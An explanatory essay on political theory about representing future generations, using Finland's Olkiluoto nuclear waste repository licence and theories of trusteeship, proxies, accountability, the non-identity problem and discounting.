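# Do present trustees protect future generations better than alternatives?

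## What does it mean to be a trustee for people not yet born?

A trustee must use the power or property they hold to benefit someone else, called the beneficiary, and uses their own judgement about what serves that person. The idea comes from property law, and political theorists have extended it to officials who decide on behalf of others. In debates about future generations, the beneficiaries are people not yet born. They cannot vote, sue, pay or complain, so people alive now choose who acts for them and how much power that person or body gets.

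Zwarthoed (2018) points out in *Political Representation of Future Generations* that people in public debate often use "future generations" loosely to refer to children and young people, especially when arguing over pensions. Young people can march, write to ministers and eventually vote, but people who do not exist yet cannot, and their position raises separate problems.

### A decision with effects after 2100

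On 22 October 2026 the Finnish government licensed the company Posiva to bury spent nuclear fuel in the bedrock at Olkiluoto, in western Finland. The licence is the first of its kind in the world, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva may dispose of up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, and plans to bury at most 60 a year. Burial should continue into the 2120s. Posiva will then backfill and close the tunnels, and responsibility for the fuel will pass to the Finnish state, along with the records Posiva must keep. The licence runs only to the end of 2070, according to Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026), so later governments will presumably have to decide on the remaining half-century of work.

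The fuel will stay highly radioactive for tens of thousands of years. According to TerraDaily, Lauri Parviainen, a chemist at Posiva, said that after 100,000 years it will be about as radioactive as the uranium ore it came from. Until then the design relies on copper canisters, the bentonite clay that Posiva will pack around them, and the rock.

Present companies pay for most of this. According to the Finnish economy ministry (TEM, 2026), nuclear operators must cover the full cost of managing their waste, and they have paid into a state nuclear waste fund since 1988. Later people bear the remaining risk. If canisters leak, the people living above them will face the contamination and the cost of dealing with it, and nearly all of those people will be born after 2100.

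Posiva applied for the licence and is responsible for safety, while its owners, the power companies TVO and Fortum, are responsible for the money. In 2022 the ministry invited organisations, authorities and citizens to comment. The cabinet made the final decision. STUK, the Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority, was the participant closest to a trustee for later people. Its stated mission includes protecting future generations from the harmful effects of radiation, and the government can grant a licence only if STUK supports it, according to its December 2025 notice, *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi*.

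STUK used that position. The ministry first asked for STUK's opinion by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline three times. Part of the delay came from Posiva's changes to the design. Posiva had replaced the clay in its original plans, and in December 2025 STUK still wanted proof that the new clay would hold back radioactive material for at least tens of thousands of years. STUK gave its approval on 4 August 2026 and proposed conditions. Posiva must now submit an updated long-term safety case within ten years.

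Heinz Smital, a nuclear expert at Greenpeace, warned that radioactive material could pollute groundwater if the copper canisters eventually fail, according to dpa-AFX's *Finnische Regierung gibt grünes Licht für Atommüll-Endlager*. Smital and STUK disagree about what later people need, and neither can ask them. STUK's staff work for the present Finnish state, and people born after 2100 have no say in appointing or dismissing them.

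The Finnish case is simpler than most because there was a single decision and an agency with the power to stop it. Greenhouse gas emissions come from millions of separate decisions, and no regulator reviews the total on behalf of the people who will live on the coast in 2300. *Multi-century global and regional sea-level rise commitments* (2025) estimates how much sea levels will rise by then under current climate policies. Emissions up to 2050 add about 0.3 metres to the rise that past emissions had already made unavoidable by 2020. If the same policies continue to 2090, the addition grows to 0.8 metres, of which very strict cuts could avoid about 0.6.

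### How a private trust works

A private trust separates the control of property from the benefit of it. Suppose a woman wants to provide for her son and his children, some of whom are not yet born. She transfers £1 million to a solicitor, with written instructions to pay the income to her son for his lifetime and then divide the capital among his children. She is the settlor, the person who creates the trust. The solicitor is the trustee and becomes the legal owner of the money. The son and his children are the beneficiaries. Under English law, the settlor cannot then direct the trustee or take the money back unless she kept a power to do so in the written terms.

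The trustee owes the beneficiaries several duties, of which three matter most here.

- **Loyalty.** The trustee must act for the beneficiaries alone and may not profit from the position. The solicitor may not, for example, buy the trust's assets cheaply or lend its money to a business of their own.
- **Care.** The trustee must manage the property with reasonable skill and prudence. A loss is not in itself a breach, but a loss that follows from carelessness usually is.
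- **Impartiality.** The trustee must treat the beneficiaries fairly when their interests conflict, including those who will benefit later.

Of a trustee's duties, impartiality bears most directly on future generations. Suppose the solicitor can buy either bonds that pay £70,000 a year but never grow in value, or a mix of investments that pays £40,000 a year and grows in value with inflation. The son would prefer the bonds. But if he lives another thirty years and inflation runs at 3% a year, the bonds will leave his children capital worth about £410,000 in today's money, while the mixed investments will leave them the full £1 million. A trustee who chose the bonds just to please the son would be favouring him over the later beneficiaries.

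Beneficiaries can enforce these duties by demanding accounts and taking the trustee to court. A judge can order the trustee to repay losses from their own money, can undo some transactions, and can replace the trustee.

The law already makes some provision for beneficiaries who do not exist yet. A court can appoint someone to argue for unborn grandchildren in a dispute. Under the Variation of Trusts Act 1958, English courts can also consent to changes in a trust's terms on behalf of unborn beneficiaries, if the changes benefit them. But the grandchildren belong to a known family, and once they are adults they can go to court themselves, quite possibly while the trustee is still alive. English law also requires beneficiaries' interests in most new private trusts to take effect within 125 years. Spent nuclear fuel takes 800 times as long, or 100,000 years, to decay to the radioactivity level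 of uranium ore.

### What remains when the beneficiary does not exist

Only some parts of this structure still apply when the beneficiaries are all the people who will live in a country or on the planet.

| Part of the private trust | Trust for people not yet born |
|---|---|
| A settlor sets written terms | Mostly missing. A constitution or statute sometimes supplies terms, but later legislators can usually amend them |
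| The trustee holds identifiable property | Survives for a fund or a forest. Hard to apply to the climate or to public debt |
| Loyalty | Survives as a standard, but present decision-makers often gain from the choices they judge |
| Care | Survives. Experts can assess risks and check whether decision-makers took them seriously |
| Impartiality | Survives as a standard, without agreed weights for each generation |
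| Beneficiaries can sue | Missing, unless the law allows living people to sue in their place |
| The trustee repays losses | Missing. The people responsible will usually be dead before the losses appear |

The solicitor in the example has no share in the £1 million, and trust law is strict about conflicts of interest because trustees can hide them. A present generation acting as trustee for later ones is in a much weaker position because it lives off the same soil, public finances and atmosphere it is supposed to preserve. In trust terms, consuming more of them looks like a trustee paying themselves from the fund. Finland reduced this conflict by making nuclear operators pay for waste disposal in advance, and by giving an agency that does not sell electricity the power to withhold approval.

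The loss of enforcement is harder to repair, because future people cannot appoint, instruct or dismiss their representative. Whoever enforces the trust must be a living person, such as a judge, voter, journalist or official, who has the same conflict of interest as the trustee. Infants and people with severe dementia cannot give instructions either, but their guardians face two checks that are missing for someone born in 2300. An infant grows up and can complain about a bad guardian, and others can see how a person with dementia is faring.

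Calling present people trustees for future generations describes a duty but provides no way to enforce it. Some legal doctrines are meant to make the duty enforceable by treating natural resources, or the whole planet, as property that present people hold in trust. Their success depends on whether courts will hear the claims.

### Trustees, delegates and proxies

A delegate is a representative who carries out the expressed wishes of constituents. Edmund Burke gave the best-known statement of the difference between a delegate and a trustee on 3 November 1774, when the voters of Bristol had just elected him and Henry Cruger to the British Parliament. Cruger had said that voters should be able to give their members binding instructions. Burke disagreed in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. He accepted that a representative should put his constituents' interests before his own, but he refused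 to give up his opinion for them, and told them: "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". He called that judgment "a trust from Providence", for which he held himself answerable. He also held that a member sits in Parliament for the whole nation, so the man whom Bristol elects "is not a member of Bristol, but he is a member of Parliament" (reproduced in Bristol Ideas' *LifetimeForJustice Edmund Burke*, 2022).

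No one can be a delegate for people not yet born, because they have expressed no wishes. Anyone who acts for them must rely on judgement, as Burke did. But Burke's voters could still get rid of him. He went against their views on several issues, including trade with Ireland, and by 1780 they were so discontented that he withdrew from the poll and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. An editor introducing Burke's speech writes that he may well have been right on these issues. If so, the threat of dismissal drove out a good trustee, which is a drawback of accountability. People who want to insulate guardians of the future from elections often have such cases in mind, but insulation protects bad trustees just as well.

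A proxy is a person, body or system that stands in for those who cannot take part in a decision. The term is wider than "trustee", because a proxy need not hold any power or property. Zwarthoed lists a proposal to give children the vote and let their parents cast it, which would make those parents proxies with a small amount of real power. A citizen whom the organisers of a public meeting ask to speak as a resident of 2060 is also a proxy, but may have no power at all. The Greenpeace expert who warned about groundwater was a self-appointed proxy, and the Finnish government was free to ignore him, whereas STUK could block the licence.

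### Presentism and the candidates

Presentism is a bias in laws and decisions that favours people alive now over people who will live later. Zwarthoed, who takes the idea from the political theorists Dennis Thompson and Simon Caney, traces it mainly to accountability. Elected officials answer to present voters and interest groups, so they have little reason to ask either for sacrifices on behalf of people who will never vote for them. The United Nations' Brundtland Report said in 1987 that "future generations do not vote; they have no political or financial power". To call a decision presentist is to claim that it gives later people less weight than some defensible standard would require. Showing that it favours the living is not enough, because they may sometimes have the stronger claim, so critics need to say what standard they are using.

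Reformers can try to change people's attitudes or to change institutions. Zwarthoed considers changing attitudes difficult because distant strangers can neither threaten people nor win their sympathy. Some institutional reforms need no trustee, such as tying politicians' pensions to the long-term results of their decisions. Others create a dedicated body, which is a commissioner, ombudsman, committee or council whose stated task is to represent future generations. The Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future is one example, but STUK is not, because future generations are only one of the groups it protects. The case for a dedicated body is that parents, environmentalists and the young share only some of future people's interests, so someone should have the job of pointing out how a policy will affect future generations.

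The main candidates for the role of trustee or proxy are:

- ordinary government, meaning the ministers, legislators and regulators who answer to present voters
- dedicated bodies
- courts and constitutions, where judges apply legal duties towards later generations
- protected funds, which set money aside under rules that make it hard to spend early, as with the Finnish nuclear waste fund
- citizens whom organisers ask to speak as future people
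- AI systems that would model or represent long-term interests

### What "better" means

A claim that one of these protects future people better than another needs a named alternative, a measure and a time span. For the Finnish repository, one alternative is to keep the fuel above ground. Germany does this with its high-level waste, which dpa-AFX reports is in sixteen interim stores while the country looks for a permanent site. A well-guarded store may contain the waste as well as a deep tunnel for fifty years, and it leaves later people freer to change the plan, but over ten thousand years it protects them only if every generation keeps guarding and rebuilding it. Smital's alternative is a repository that relies more on the surrounding rock and less on copper. Someone who measures success by radiation doses may rank these options differently from someone who measures it by cost or freedom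 of choice.

How we should judge a trustee also depends on why we want one. Zwarthoed separates two arguments for representing future people, one from justice and one from democracy. According to the argument from justice, representation is a means to a fair distribution between generations, and a society should abandon it if it fails to achieve this or does more harm than good. According to the argument from democracy, future people should have a voice because present decisions affect them. A commissioner whom every minister ignores fails by the standard of justice but might still have some democratic value. Whether a trustee protects anyone falls under the argument from justice, so answering it requires evidence about results.

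Three questions make it possible to compare the candidates on the same terms.

1. **Who can correct it?** Someone must be able to notice that the trustee is acting badly and then overrule, replace or restrain it. For STUK these are Finnish ministers, legislators and judges, all of whom belong to the present.
2. **What power does it have?** Soft powers are advice, reports and publicity. Hard powers can delay, block or legally challenge a decision or compel a reply. STUK has hard power, because the government cannot issue a licence without its support and Posiva cannot start operating before it has made a final inspection.
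3. **What evidence shows that it changed outcomes?** The test is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under a different trustee or under none. STUK's review took more than two and a half years longer than the ministry first asked, and Posiva had to supply further analysis of its new clay. That is good evidence of an effect on the procedure. Evidence that people in the distant future will be safer as a result is much weaker, since it rests on models of how clay, copper and rock will behave over periods that no one can observe.

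## Who can speak for future people when they cannot appoint or dismiss anyone?

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) defines representation as making present someone or something that is not literally there. Theorists usually apply two formal tests to decide whether a politician is properly a representative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*. Authorisation is the process, such as an election or appointment, by which the representative gets the position. Accountability is constituents' ability to punish bad service afterwards, usually by voting for someone else. Neither test measures how well a representative behaves, so a politician can pass both and still serve people badly. But authorisation and accountability do give constituents some control over their representatives, which people not yet born lack.

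### Three missing controls

Someone born in 2150 cannot vote for a commissioner who takes office in 2026. Santos Campos (2020) reports in *Representing the Future* that some theorists suggest later approval could replace a vote. But that approval would come too late to help anyone choose between candidates now, and every candidate can predict that they will receive it.

Future people cannot dismiss their representatives either. Thompson points out in *Representing Future Generations* (2010) that the representatives will be gone by the time future people exist. Later generations can still blame them after their death, and Thompson would like trustees whose only political ambition is "fame after death", a phrase he takes from Thomas Hobbes. But concern for reputation after death restrains only trustees who care what people they will never meet think of them.

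The trustee also lacks a source of information that members of parliament have. Constituents write letters and complain to newspapers when their member misunderstands what they need, but future people cannot correct anyone's misunderstanding of their interests. Many reformers want an ombudsman for future generations, but ombudsmen traditionally investigate complaints from the people affected, and Rose (2016), in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, notes that future generations cannot complain. Living citizens would have to complain for them, and Rose warns against assuming that ordinary citizens are better qualified to do so than anyone else.

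Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey (2019), in *Enfranchising the future*, suggest that future people's inability to elect or dismiss their proxies might matter less if we could accurately foresee what they will need. We cannot, and we know less the further ahead we look. Future people will also disagree among themselves, so they may have no single interest. A proxy can therefore promote a private agenda in their name with little risk of being proved wrong.

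Since we are the future people of the past, Santos Campos (2024) tests these ideas in *The Semi-Future Democracy* by asking whether medieval landlords governed us and whether past dictators represented us when they spoke about their nation's future. He reports that his students often disagree about such questions even when they all seem to agree that we have duties to future people. Perhaps a duty to protect someone can exist without representation. A guardian has a duty to protect an infant, for example, but nobody says that the infant has acted through the guardian, the way Americans say that the people have acted through Congress.

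Ludvig Beckman, another political theorist, argues that democracy does not require representation for future people. In his view, laws bind people only while a living majority keeps them, so people in 2150 will live under laws that they could repeal. Rose replies that people born just after a law passes will be a minority ruled by an older majority for decades. He adds that decisions have physical and economic effects as well as legal ones. For example, a parliament in 2150 could repeal every energy law of the 2020s, but that would not reverse the rise in sea level.

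Future people cannot vote, so the living need another reason to trust whoever speaks for them. According to teaching notes from Lancaster University, when the people represented are absent and nobody can authorise a speaker or hold the speaker to account, knowledge is the only remaining basis for a claim to represent them. Some theorists try to reduce how much a proxy needs to know. Others look for people who know more, or have a living judge stand in for the absent voters.

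### Thompson's democratic trusteeship

Thompson would have trustees protect later citizens' control over their own decisions. His argument runs as follows.

1. Citizens should have a voice in the laws that bind them, and future citizens cannot have one now.
2. Nobody knows much about what distant citizens will want. They may not care for national parks, and they may not need renewable fuels.
3. Whatever they want, they will need some way of deciding on it together.
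4. Present citizens should therefore act as trustees of the democratic process, and leave later citizens to judge their own welfare.

Thompson offers two versions of the duty. The less demanding one adapts John Locke's condition that anyone who takes land must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Similarly, present citizens must leave their successors at least as much capacity for collective decisions as they have themselves. A parliament that raised the majority needed to change a tax law from half to four-fifths would probably breach this duty. The more demanding version requires present citizens to give later citizens as much control as possible without starting to lose control over their own decisions. Thompson does not choose between the two, though he worries that the second may be too demanding.

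Thompson's trustees would sit on an independent commission or a citizens' assembly. They could temporarily stop a law that would seriously damage future democratic capacity, subject to judicial review, and could require governments to justify such damage in writing. His model is the Roman tribune of the plebs, an official who could veto laws on behalf of a class with no other representation. Since future voters cannot discipline the trustees, Thompson relies on the role itself to guide their conduct. He cites studies showing that a role can change its holder's attitudes and behaviour, sometimes for the better.

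The proposal requires little guesswork. It also avoids the non-identity problem (a policy can change who is born), because the duty concerns a process and does not depend on who later uses it. Rose objects that insisting on self-determination for later people already imposes a present value on them, since they might be content to live under their ancestors' rules. He accepts that some imposition is unavoidable and recommends "reflective paternalism", which means admitting that we shape later lives and considering later people's right to decide.

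A more damaging objection is that the duty leaves out so much. A country could meet it by passing on fair elections and honest courts, even if it also left contaminated groundwater. Thompson can answer that self-government depends on robust social institutions, so a disaster that destroyed them would breach the duty. But that answer doesn't cover a slow rise in cancer deaths, which would leave parliament working normally.

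### The hypothetical acceptance criterion

*Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?* (Byskov and Hyams, 2022) starts from the political theorist Michael Saward's view of representation as a claim that the people concerned can accept or reject.

1. Normally, someone represents a group only if its members accept them.
2. People not yet born cannot accept or reject anyone.
3. Where real acceptance is impossible, hypothetical acceptance is better than no test at all. A relative who consents to treatment for an unconscious patient has to ask what the patient would have chosen.
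4. A legitimate representative of future people must therefore be willing and able to act in a way that we can reasonably expect them to approve of.

Byskov and Hyams admit that almost anyone could claim to meet this standard, so they derive two practical tests from it. Under the epistemic test, the representative must have lived with the harmful effects of climate change, or with the hazards it will make worse. Advisers can explain the science, but they cannot easily convey what it is like to lose a home or a harvest. Under the motivational test, the representative must want to represent later people fairly. Because candidates can fake that motivation, Byskov and Hyams cite Daniel Batson's hypothesis that empathy for a group produces a real wish to help it, and studies finding that similar experiences often produce empathy.

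Both tests favour communities that climate change has already harmed. An international body would give particular weight to the people worst hit worldwide, while each country would choose from its own population. European candidates might include people who lived through the 2021 floods in Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands.

One weakness of the medical analogy is that a relative has known the patient for years and can remember what she said about hospitals, but nobody has met a person born in 2150. Without that kind of evidence, saying that future people would accept a representative means little more than saying that we think she would treat them fairly. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this criticism of hypothetical agreement in general, arguing that if an arrangement is fair, the claim that people would have agreed to it adds nothing. Byskov and Hyams quote him but take no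 position, because they think their practical tests work whether or not he is right.

They also consider a conflict of interest. A flooded town might prefer sea walls, funded by debt that later people must repay, to emission cuts that mostly benefit later people. They reply that many policies help both groups, such as measures to reduce inequality, and that today's victims will feel empathy for later ones. The first reply is plausible for some policies, but it does not help when the town has to choose between the wall and the cuts. The second goes well beyond the studies of shared experience they cite, which concern empathy between living people.

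### Objective interests

Some things are bad for people whatever their tastes. Thompson thinks we can reasonably assume that even people in the remote future will not want to live with toxic chemicals, foul air and chronic disease. Other theorists whom Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey survey include physiological needs and human rights among the interests we can predict. If they are right, a trustee can identify these interests without asking anyone, and critics can check whether the trustee serves them. Burke, as Pitkin reads him, similarly thought that interests have an objective reality, which helps to explain why he felt able to overrule the voters of Bristol.

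But a trustee with a list of interests must still decide how to trade one against another. Nuclear power emits little carbon dioxide, which helps people who will live on the coast in 2300, but its waste could contaminate someone's water much later. A trustee who cares about both flooding and clean water must decide how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey expect generations to differ over how climate policy should spread costs and benefits over time. For example, a measure that suits people in 2100 may burden people in 2200.

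A short list also leaves out much of what governments decide, including pensions, borrowing and the layout of cities. Adding autonomy to the list would cover more of these decisions, but the philosopher Anja Karnein has raised a difficulty with this. Respecting people's autonomy usually means respecting the preferences they actually hold, and a trustee who has never heard those preferences can only guess at them. The list works best as a minimum standard. A trustee who lets poison into the groundwater fails to meet it, but it provides no way to rank two trustees who both keep the water clean.

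### Accountability to a substitute

Someone other than the beneficiary can also hold a trustee to account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the political scientist Jane Mansbridge's distinction between two meanings of accountability, which are punishing representatives for bad conduct and making them explain what they did and why. Living people can do both, since a parliament can question a commissioner every year and refuse to renew the appointment, and a court can require reasons for a decision. Mansbridge adds that careful selection is more efficient than constant monitoring when a representative already wants what the constituents want. Future people would need someone else to select their representatives.

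Courts can also decide who may speak for future people. According to Andrew Rehfeld, a political theorist, people become representatives when the relevant audience accepts them as such, whether or not the people they represent agreed. The Philippine Supreme Court accepted a group of minors in this way in 1993, when it allowed them to sue on behalf of later generations. Rehfeld lets the audience apply any rule it thinks appropriate, so a court could in principle accept a mining company as a representative of the unborn. Karnein and others want tighter rules. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey find that courts have looked for some match between a claimant's interests or record and what future people need.

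Santos Campos objects that the substitute then becomes the proxy's real principal. The proxy's office and legal duty to future people exist only because present law creates them. He argues that such proxies, if they represent anyone, represent the present political system, which has chosen to bring future interests into its debates.

Although future people cannot dismiss a commissioner who acts for them, a judge can still check whether the commissioner took a bribe, ignored the evidence or skipped a required consultation, much as a judge would examine a private trustee's care and loyalty. But the judge knows no more than the commissioner about what people born in 2150 will value.

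### A hard case: when to close the repository

Suppose the Finnish government appoints Aino and Pekka as proxies for the people who will live near Olkiluoto in 2500, and asks them whether Posiva should close the tunnels in the 2120s as planned. Neither has money or a career at stake, and both accept STUK's data on copper, clay and rock.

Aino wants the tunnels closed on schedule. Open tunnels need pumps, guards and a budget every year, and she doubts that any state can promise those for centuries. If a war or bankruptcy drove the staff away in 2250, people in 2500 would inherit an abandoned, half-open repository. Pekka wants the tunnels to stay open until 2300 so later engineers could inspect the canisters and replace any that were failing. They might also find a use for the uranium. He thinks it is arrogant to make the fuel hard to reach based on what we know today.

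Thompson's principle gives no clear answer. Keeping the tunnels open gives people in 2200 more control, but it could leave people in 2500 with less if the guards have gone by then. In any case, Thompson's trustees would be responsible for democratic procedures, and a closed tunnel does not stop anyone voting. Objective interests do not help much either, because Aino and Pekka both want clean water but disagree about whether Finland or the copper is likely to fail first.

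The hypothetical acceptance criterion leads to a similar deadlock. Byskov and Hyams wrote only about climate planning, but their epistemic test could extend to people who have lived near a leaking waste store. Two such people could easily disagree as Aino and Pekka do. One might have learned never to trust a government to keep guarding waste, and the other never to trust an engineer who calls a container permanent. The residents of 2500 would probably accept Aino if Finland had collapsed, or Pekka if Finland had prospered but the canisters had leaked, and nobody in the 2020s knows which will happen.

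A court or parliament can give Finland a decision, which is valuable because endless delay is itself a choice to leave the fuel where it is. But the decision would not show which proxy had understood later people correctly. Lawyers who disagree about what a living client wants can ask her, while these proxies cannot ask the people they represent. Research on copper might narrow one part of the dispute, but it would not establish how stable Finland will be in 2250 or how later people will weigh safety against freedom of choice.

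### Young people as proxies

Supporters of youth representation argue that young people are already part of the constituency of the future, because they will live longer with the results of present decisions than older people will and share more of their lives with people not yet born. Morocco reserves 30 parliamentary seats for people under 40. Elsewhere, members of parliament are usually much older than the public. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey cite 2016 figures that put the average age of parliamentarians worldwide at 53, against a median age of 26 for the world's population.

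The lives of today's young people will overlap with those of future generations, but only for a short time. A child born in 2026 who lives to 90 will die in 2116. To meet someone born in 2150, that child would have to live to 124, longer than anyone is known to have lived. The interests of young people and later generations can diverge well before then. Young people may prefer sea defences that protect them by 2050 to emission cuts whose main benefits come after 2100.

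Santos Campos offers the most careful version of the argument, and it concerns children of all ages. He argues that governments must represent every living person whose important interests their binding decisions affect, including children, even though they cannot vote. Children have interests now in things that will happen later, such as living out a normal lifespan and becoming full citizens. A child born eighteen years from now will have the same interests. He concludes that if governments always represent the children alive at the time, they will indirectly take account of people who do not exist yet, though he does not claim that this amounts to representing them.

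The argument works best for things that each generation passes directly to the next, such as schools, courts and public finances. A government that ruins the schools harms living children, who can then pass on less to their own. The argument works badly for harms that skip the generations in between. If a canister at Olkiluoto leaks in 5,000 years, the leak will harm no child alive today, so a parliament could serve those children perfectly and still fail the people it does harm.

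Evidence on how young people make decisions about the future is thin and contradictory. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey cite a 2004 study suggesting that older people discount the future more heavily than the young, and a 2010 study suggesting the reverse. Santos Campos cites research suggesting that young adults think more in terms of urgency and take more risks than older adults. Some theorists argue that people with less of their own future at stake may judge more impartially between present and later benefits. Young members of parliament also still need votes at the next election, often from an electorate in which older people vote at higher rates.

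Thompson considers extra votes for parents and a maximum voting age, and he sees both mainly as remedies for unfairness between generations alive at the same time. It seems right to judge youth quotas the same way, since they give living young people a fairer share of power, and young people can say for themselves whether the quotas work.

### Who selects, pays and removes the proxy

The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list seven ways to hold international bodies to account without elections. If these were applied to a commissioner for future generations, only people alive today could use them.

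| Type of accountability | How it might reach the commissioner | Who holds the power |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Dismissal, or a narrower job | The minister or president in charge |
| Supervisory | Formal review of the office's work | A parliamentary committee |
| Fiscal | A smaller budget | The finance ministry |
| Legal | A ruling that the commissioner broke the law | Judges |
| Market | Very little, since the office sells nothing | Investors and consumers |
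| Peer | Criticism of methods | Similar offices abroad |
| Public reputational | Bad publicity | Journalists and voters |

Some reformers have proposed that living people elect special representatives for future generations. The political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed that members of environmental groups elect them, and Kristian Skagen Ekeli proposed giving every citizen a second vote for that purpose. Dobson's scheme would give environmentalists, who disagree with one another, an extra vote that other citizens lack. Ekeli's would require the government to decide which candidates count as genuine representatives of the future, to stop ordinary parties from running their own candidates for these seats.

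Offices for future generations usually depend on elected officials, who appoint their members, set their budgets and can close them down. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that an impartial body can stand in for people who cannot act for themselves, provided it has a clear brief, relevant expertise and no dependence on the politicians in power. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey point out that parliamentary scrutiny helps to keep such an office to its brief, while parliament's control over its money and appointments threatens its independence. A constitution could make the office more independent by protecting it from closure, but the office would then lose some of the legitimacy it gets from elected politicians being able to abolish it.

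Private funding would not let future people choose or dismiss their representatives. A wealthy donor could endow a foundation to speak for people born after 2150 and make it independent of ministers and voters. But the donor would choose the first board, and the board would then choose its successors and pay and dismiss the staff.

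## How could anyone tell whether a trustee has protected the future?

A trustee's effect is the difference between two futures. If V is the value of what happens to later people, then

effect = V(future under the trustee) − V(future under a named alternative).

The second term is the counterfactual, and whether a trustee counts as having succeeded can depend on which alternative it is compared with. STUK's review of the Olkiluoto repository probably left later people safer than no review would have, but perhaps less safe than a stricter regulator's review would have.

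### Why nobody can observe the difference

Nobody can observe what would have happened under a different trustee. Finland will bury its spent nuclear fuel under the licence that STUK approved, for example, and nobody will be able to compare the result with what another regulator would have achieved. Medical researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug either, so they give the drug to a random half of a large group and compare the averages. But governments are unlikely to let researchers choose at random which of them get a commissioner for future generations.

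Results also arrive late, often after the trustee has left office. Simon Upton, New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, investigates environmental policy independently of the government. In *Submission on the inquiry into performance reporting and public accountability*, Upton (2025) told a parliamentary committee that many environmental problems will outlast two or three parliaments, and that policies usually take time to show results. He wants governments to report on long-term outcomes no more than once per parliamentary term, because frequent reports encourage them to chase short-term gains. He also thinks New Zealand evaluates too little, partly because agencies and ministers fear that a poor result will embarrass them. When several agencies work on one problem, it is also hard to tell which deserves the credit.

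Upton is talking about decades. An evaluator who cares about people born in 2150 has to rely on an early sign, such as how fast copper corrodes in wet clay, and needs separate evidence that the sign predicts the later outcome.

Another obstacle is that places where people already care about the future are the most likely to create a body to protect it. Suppose countries with a commissioner cut their emissions by 3% a year and countries without one cut them by 1%. The commissioners may have caused the difference, but it might have been just as large without them, because voters who worry about the climate are more likely both to elect governments that cut emissions and to support creating a commissioner.

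The same doubt applies to broader comparisons. Iñigo González-Ricoy reports in *Democracy and Future Generations*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, that democracies do better than autocracies for future generations on forests, public finances and early childhood education. He cites a strong correlation between democracy and an index of how much countries provide for future generations. The pages that accompany the *Intergenerational Solidarity Index* are more cautious about a similar correlation with political stability, noting that providing for the future might itself make a state more stable, or that wealth might explain both.

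Finally, only a handful of countries have had a dedicated body, and a parliamentary committee in Finland has little in common with a commissioner in Wales. If an evaluator judges that three out of four such bodies succeeded, reclassifying one success as a failure cuts the success rate from 75% to 50%.

### The non-identity problem

An evaluator who could see both futures perfectly would still have a problem, because different people would live in them. The philosopher Derek Parfit describes this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and one of his examples resembles Olkiluoto. A community buries nuclear waste in a place with no risk of an earthquake for several centuries. Long afterwards, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about the age of 40.

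1. Everyone grew from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a child a few months later, they would have had someone else.
2. A major policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few centuries, nobody alive would have existed under the other policy.
3. The people whom the radiation kills have lives worth living, even though they die early.
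4. A choice harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
5. Without this energy policy the victims would never have existed, so it did not harm them.

Parfit thought the policy was plainly wrong, and that we therefore need some other explanation of why. Philosophers have offered several.

An evaluator can compare populations instead of individuals. Parfit suggested that if the same number of people would live in either of two futures, the one with the lower quality of life is worse, even if different people would live in each. Most evaluators do this in practice, and it works well when the numbers are equal. When they differ, the evaluator must choose between total and average well-being. Using the total can mean preferring an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Using the average can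 mean treating the birth of a happy person as a loss if everyone else is slightly happier.

González-Ricoy writes that people who do not exist yet have no rights today, but that the rights they will have once born already limit what we may do. To deal with the non-identity problem, he suggests assigning these rights to future people as a type, human beings in general, rather than to particular individuals. On this view, whoever lives near Olkiluoto in 2500 has a right to clean water, and a leak would violate it. Parfit objected to arguments of this kind that people who knew they owed their existence to the policy behind the leak might be glad of it and waive the right. A defender can reply that they have not waived it yet, and that a trustee should not act on consent that nobody has given.

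Some philosophers reject step 4. They hold that a choice also harms people if it leaves them below a decent minimum, even if they would not otherwise exist. On this view, an evaluator can check whether a trustee's choices leave future people below that minimum.

David Boonin accepts the conclusion, arguing that the steps are sound and that such policies wrong nobody. Few philosophers agree with him. González-Ricoy thinks most philosophers probably believe the problem can be overcome.

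Of these replies, comparing populations lets an evaluator rank trustees, while rights and minimum standards mostly produce a pass or a fail. The problem doesn't arise for people who are already alive, such as a two-year-old who will be 90 in 2114. A policy can make that child worse off in the ordinary sense.

### Discounting

The evaluator must also decide how much a loss in 2126 counts compared with the same loss today. Economists usually apply a discount rate, which reduces a future amount by a fixed percentage for every year of delay. With a rate r and a delay of t years, an amount X counts today as X / (1 + r)^t. A loss of 1,000,000 in 100 years counts as about 370,000 at 1% a year and about 20,000 at 4%. Two evaluators who agreed on every fact about a trustee could therefore differ almost nineteenfold in how they value that loss.

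The effect of discounting grows with time. At a discount rate of 1%, a loss of 1,000,000 in 1,000 years counts as about 48. At 4% it counts as far less than 0.01, so an evaluator who used that rate would give almost no weight to a leak from the nuclear waste canisters at Olkiluoto in the year 3026.

The economist Frank Ramsey's work of the 1920s gave rise to a standard formula that separates two reasons for discounting:

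r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 1, this part of the formula gives a rate of 2%. Discounting for this reason is not presentist, because £100 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. If a disaster instead makes later people poorer than us, g is negative and their losses should count for more.

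The dispute is about δ (delta), the rate at which well-being itself counts for less simply because it comes later. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics for the British government set δ at 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. The economist William Nordhaus, who criticised the review, used 1.5%. Well-being in 2126 counts for about 90% as much as well-being today at Stern's rate, and about 23% as much at Nordhaus's.

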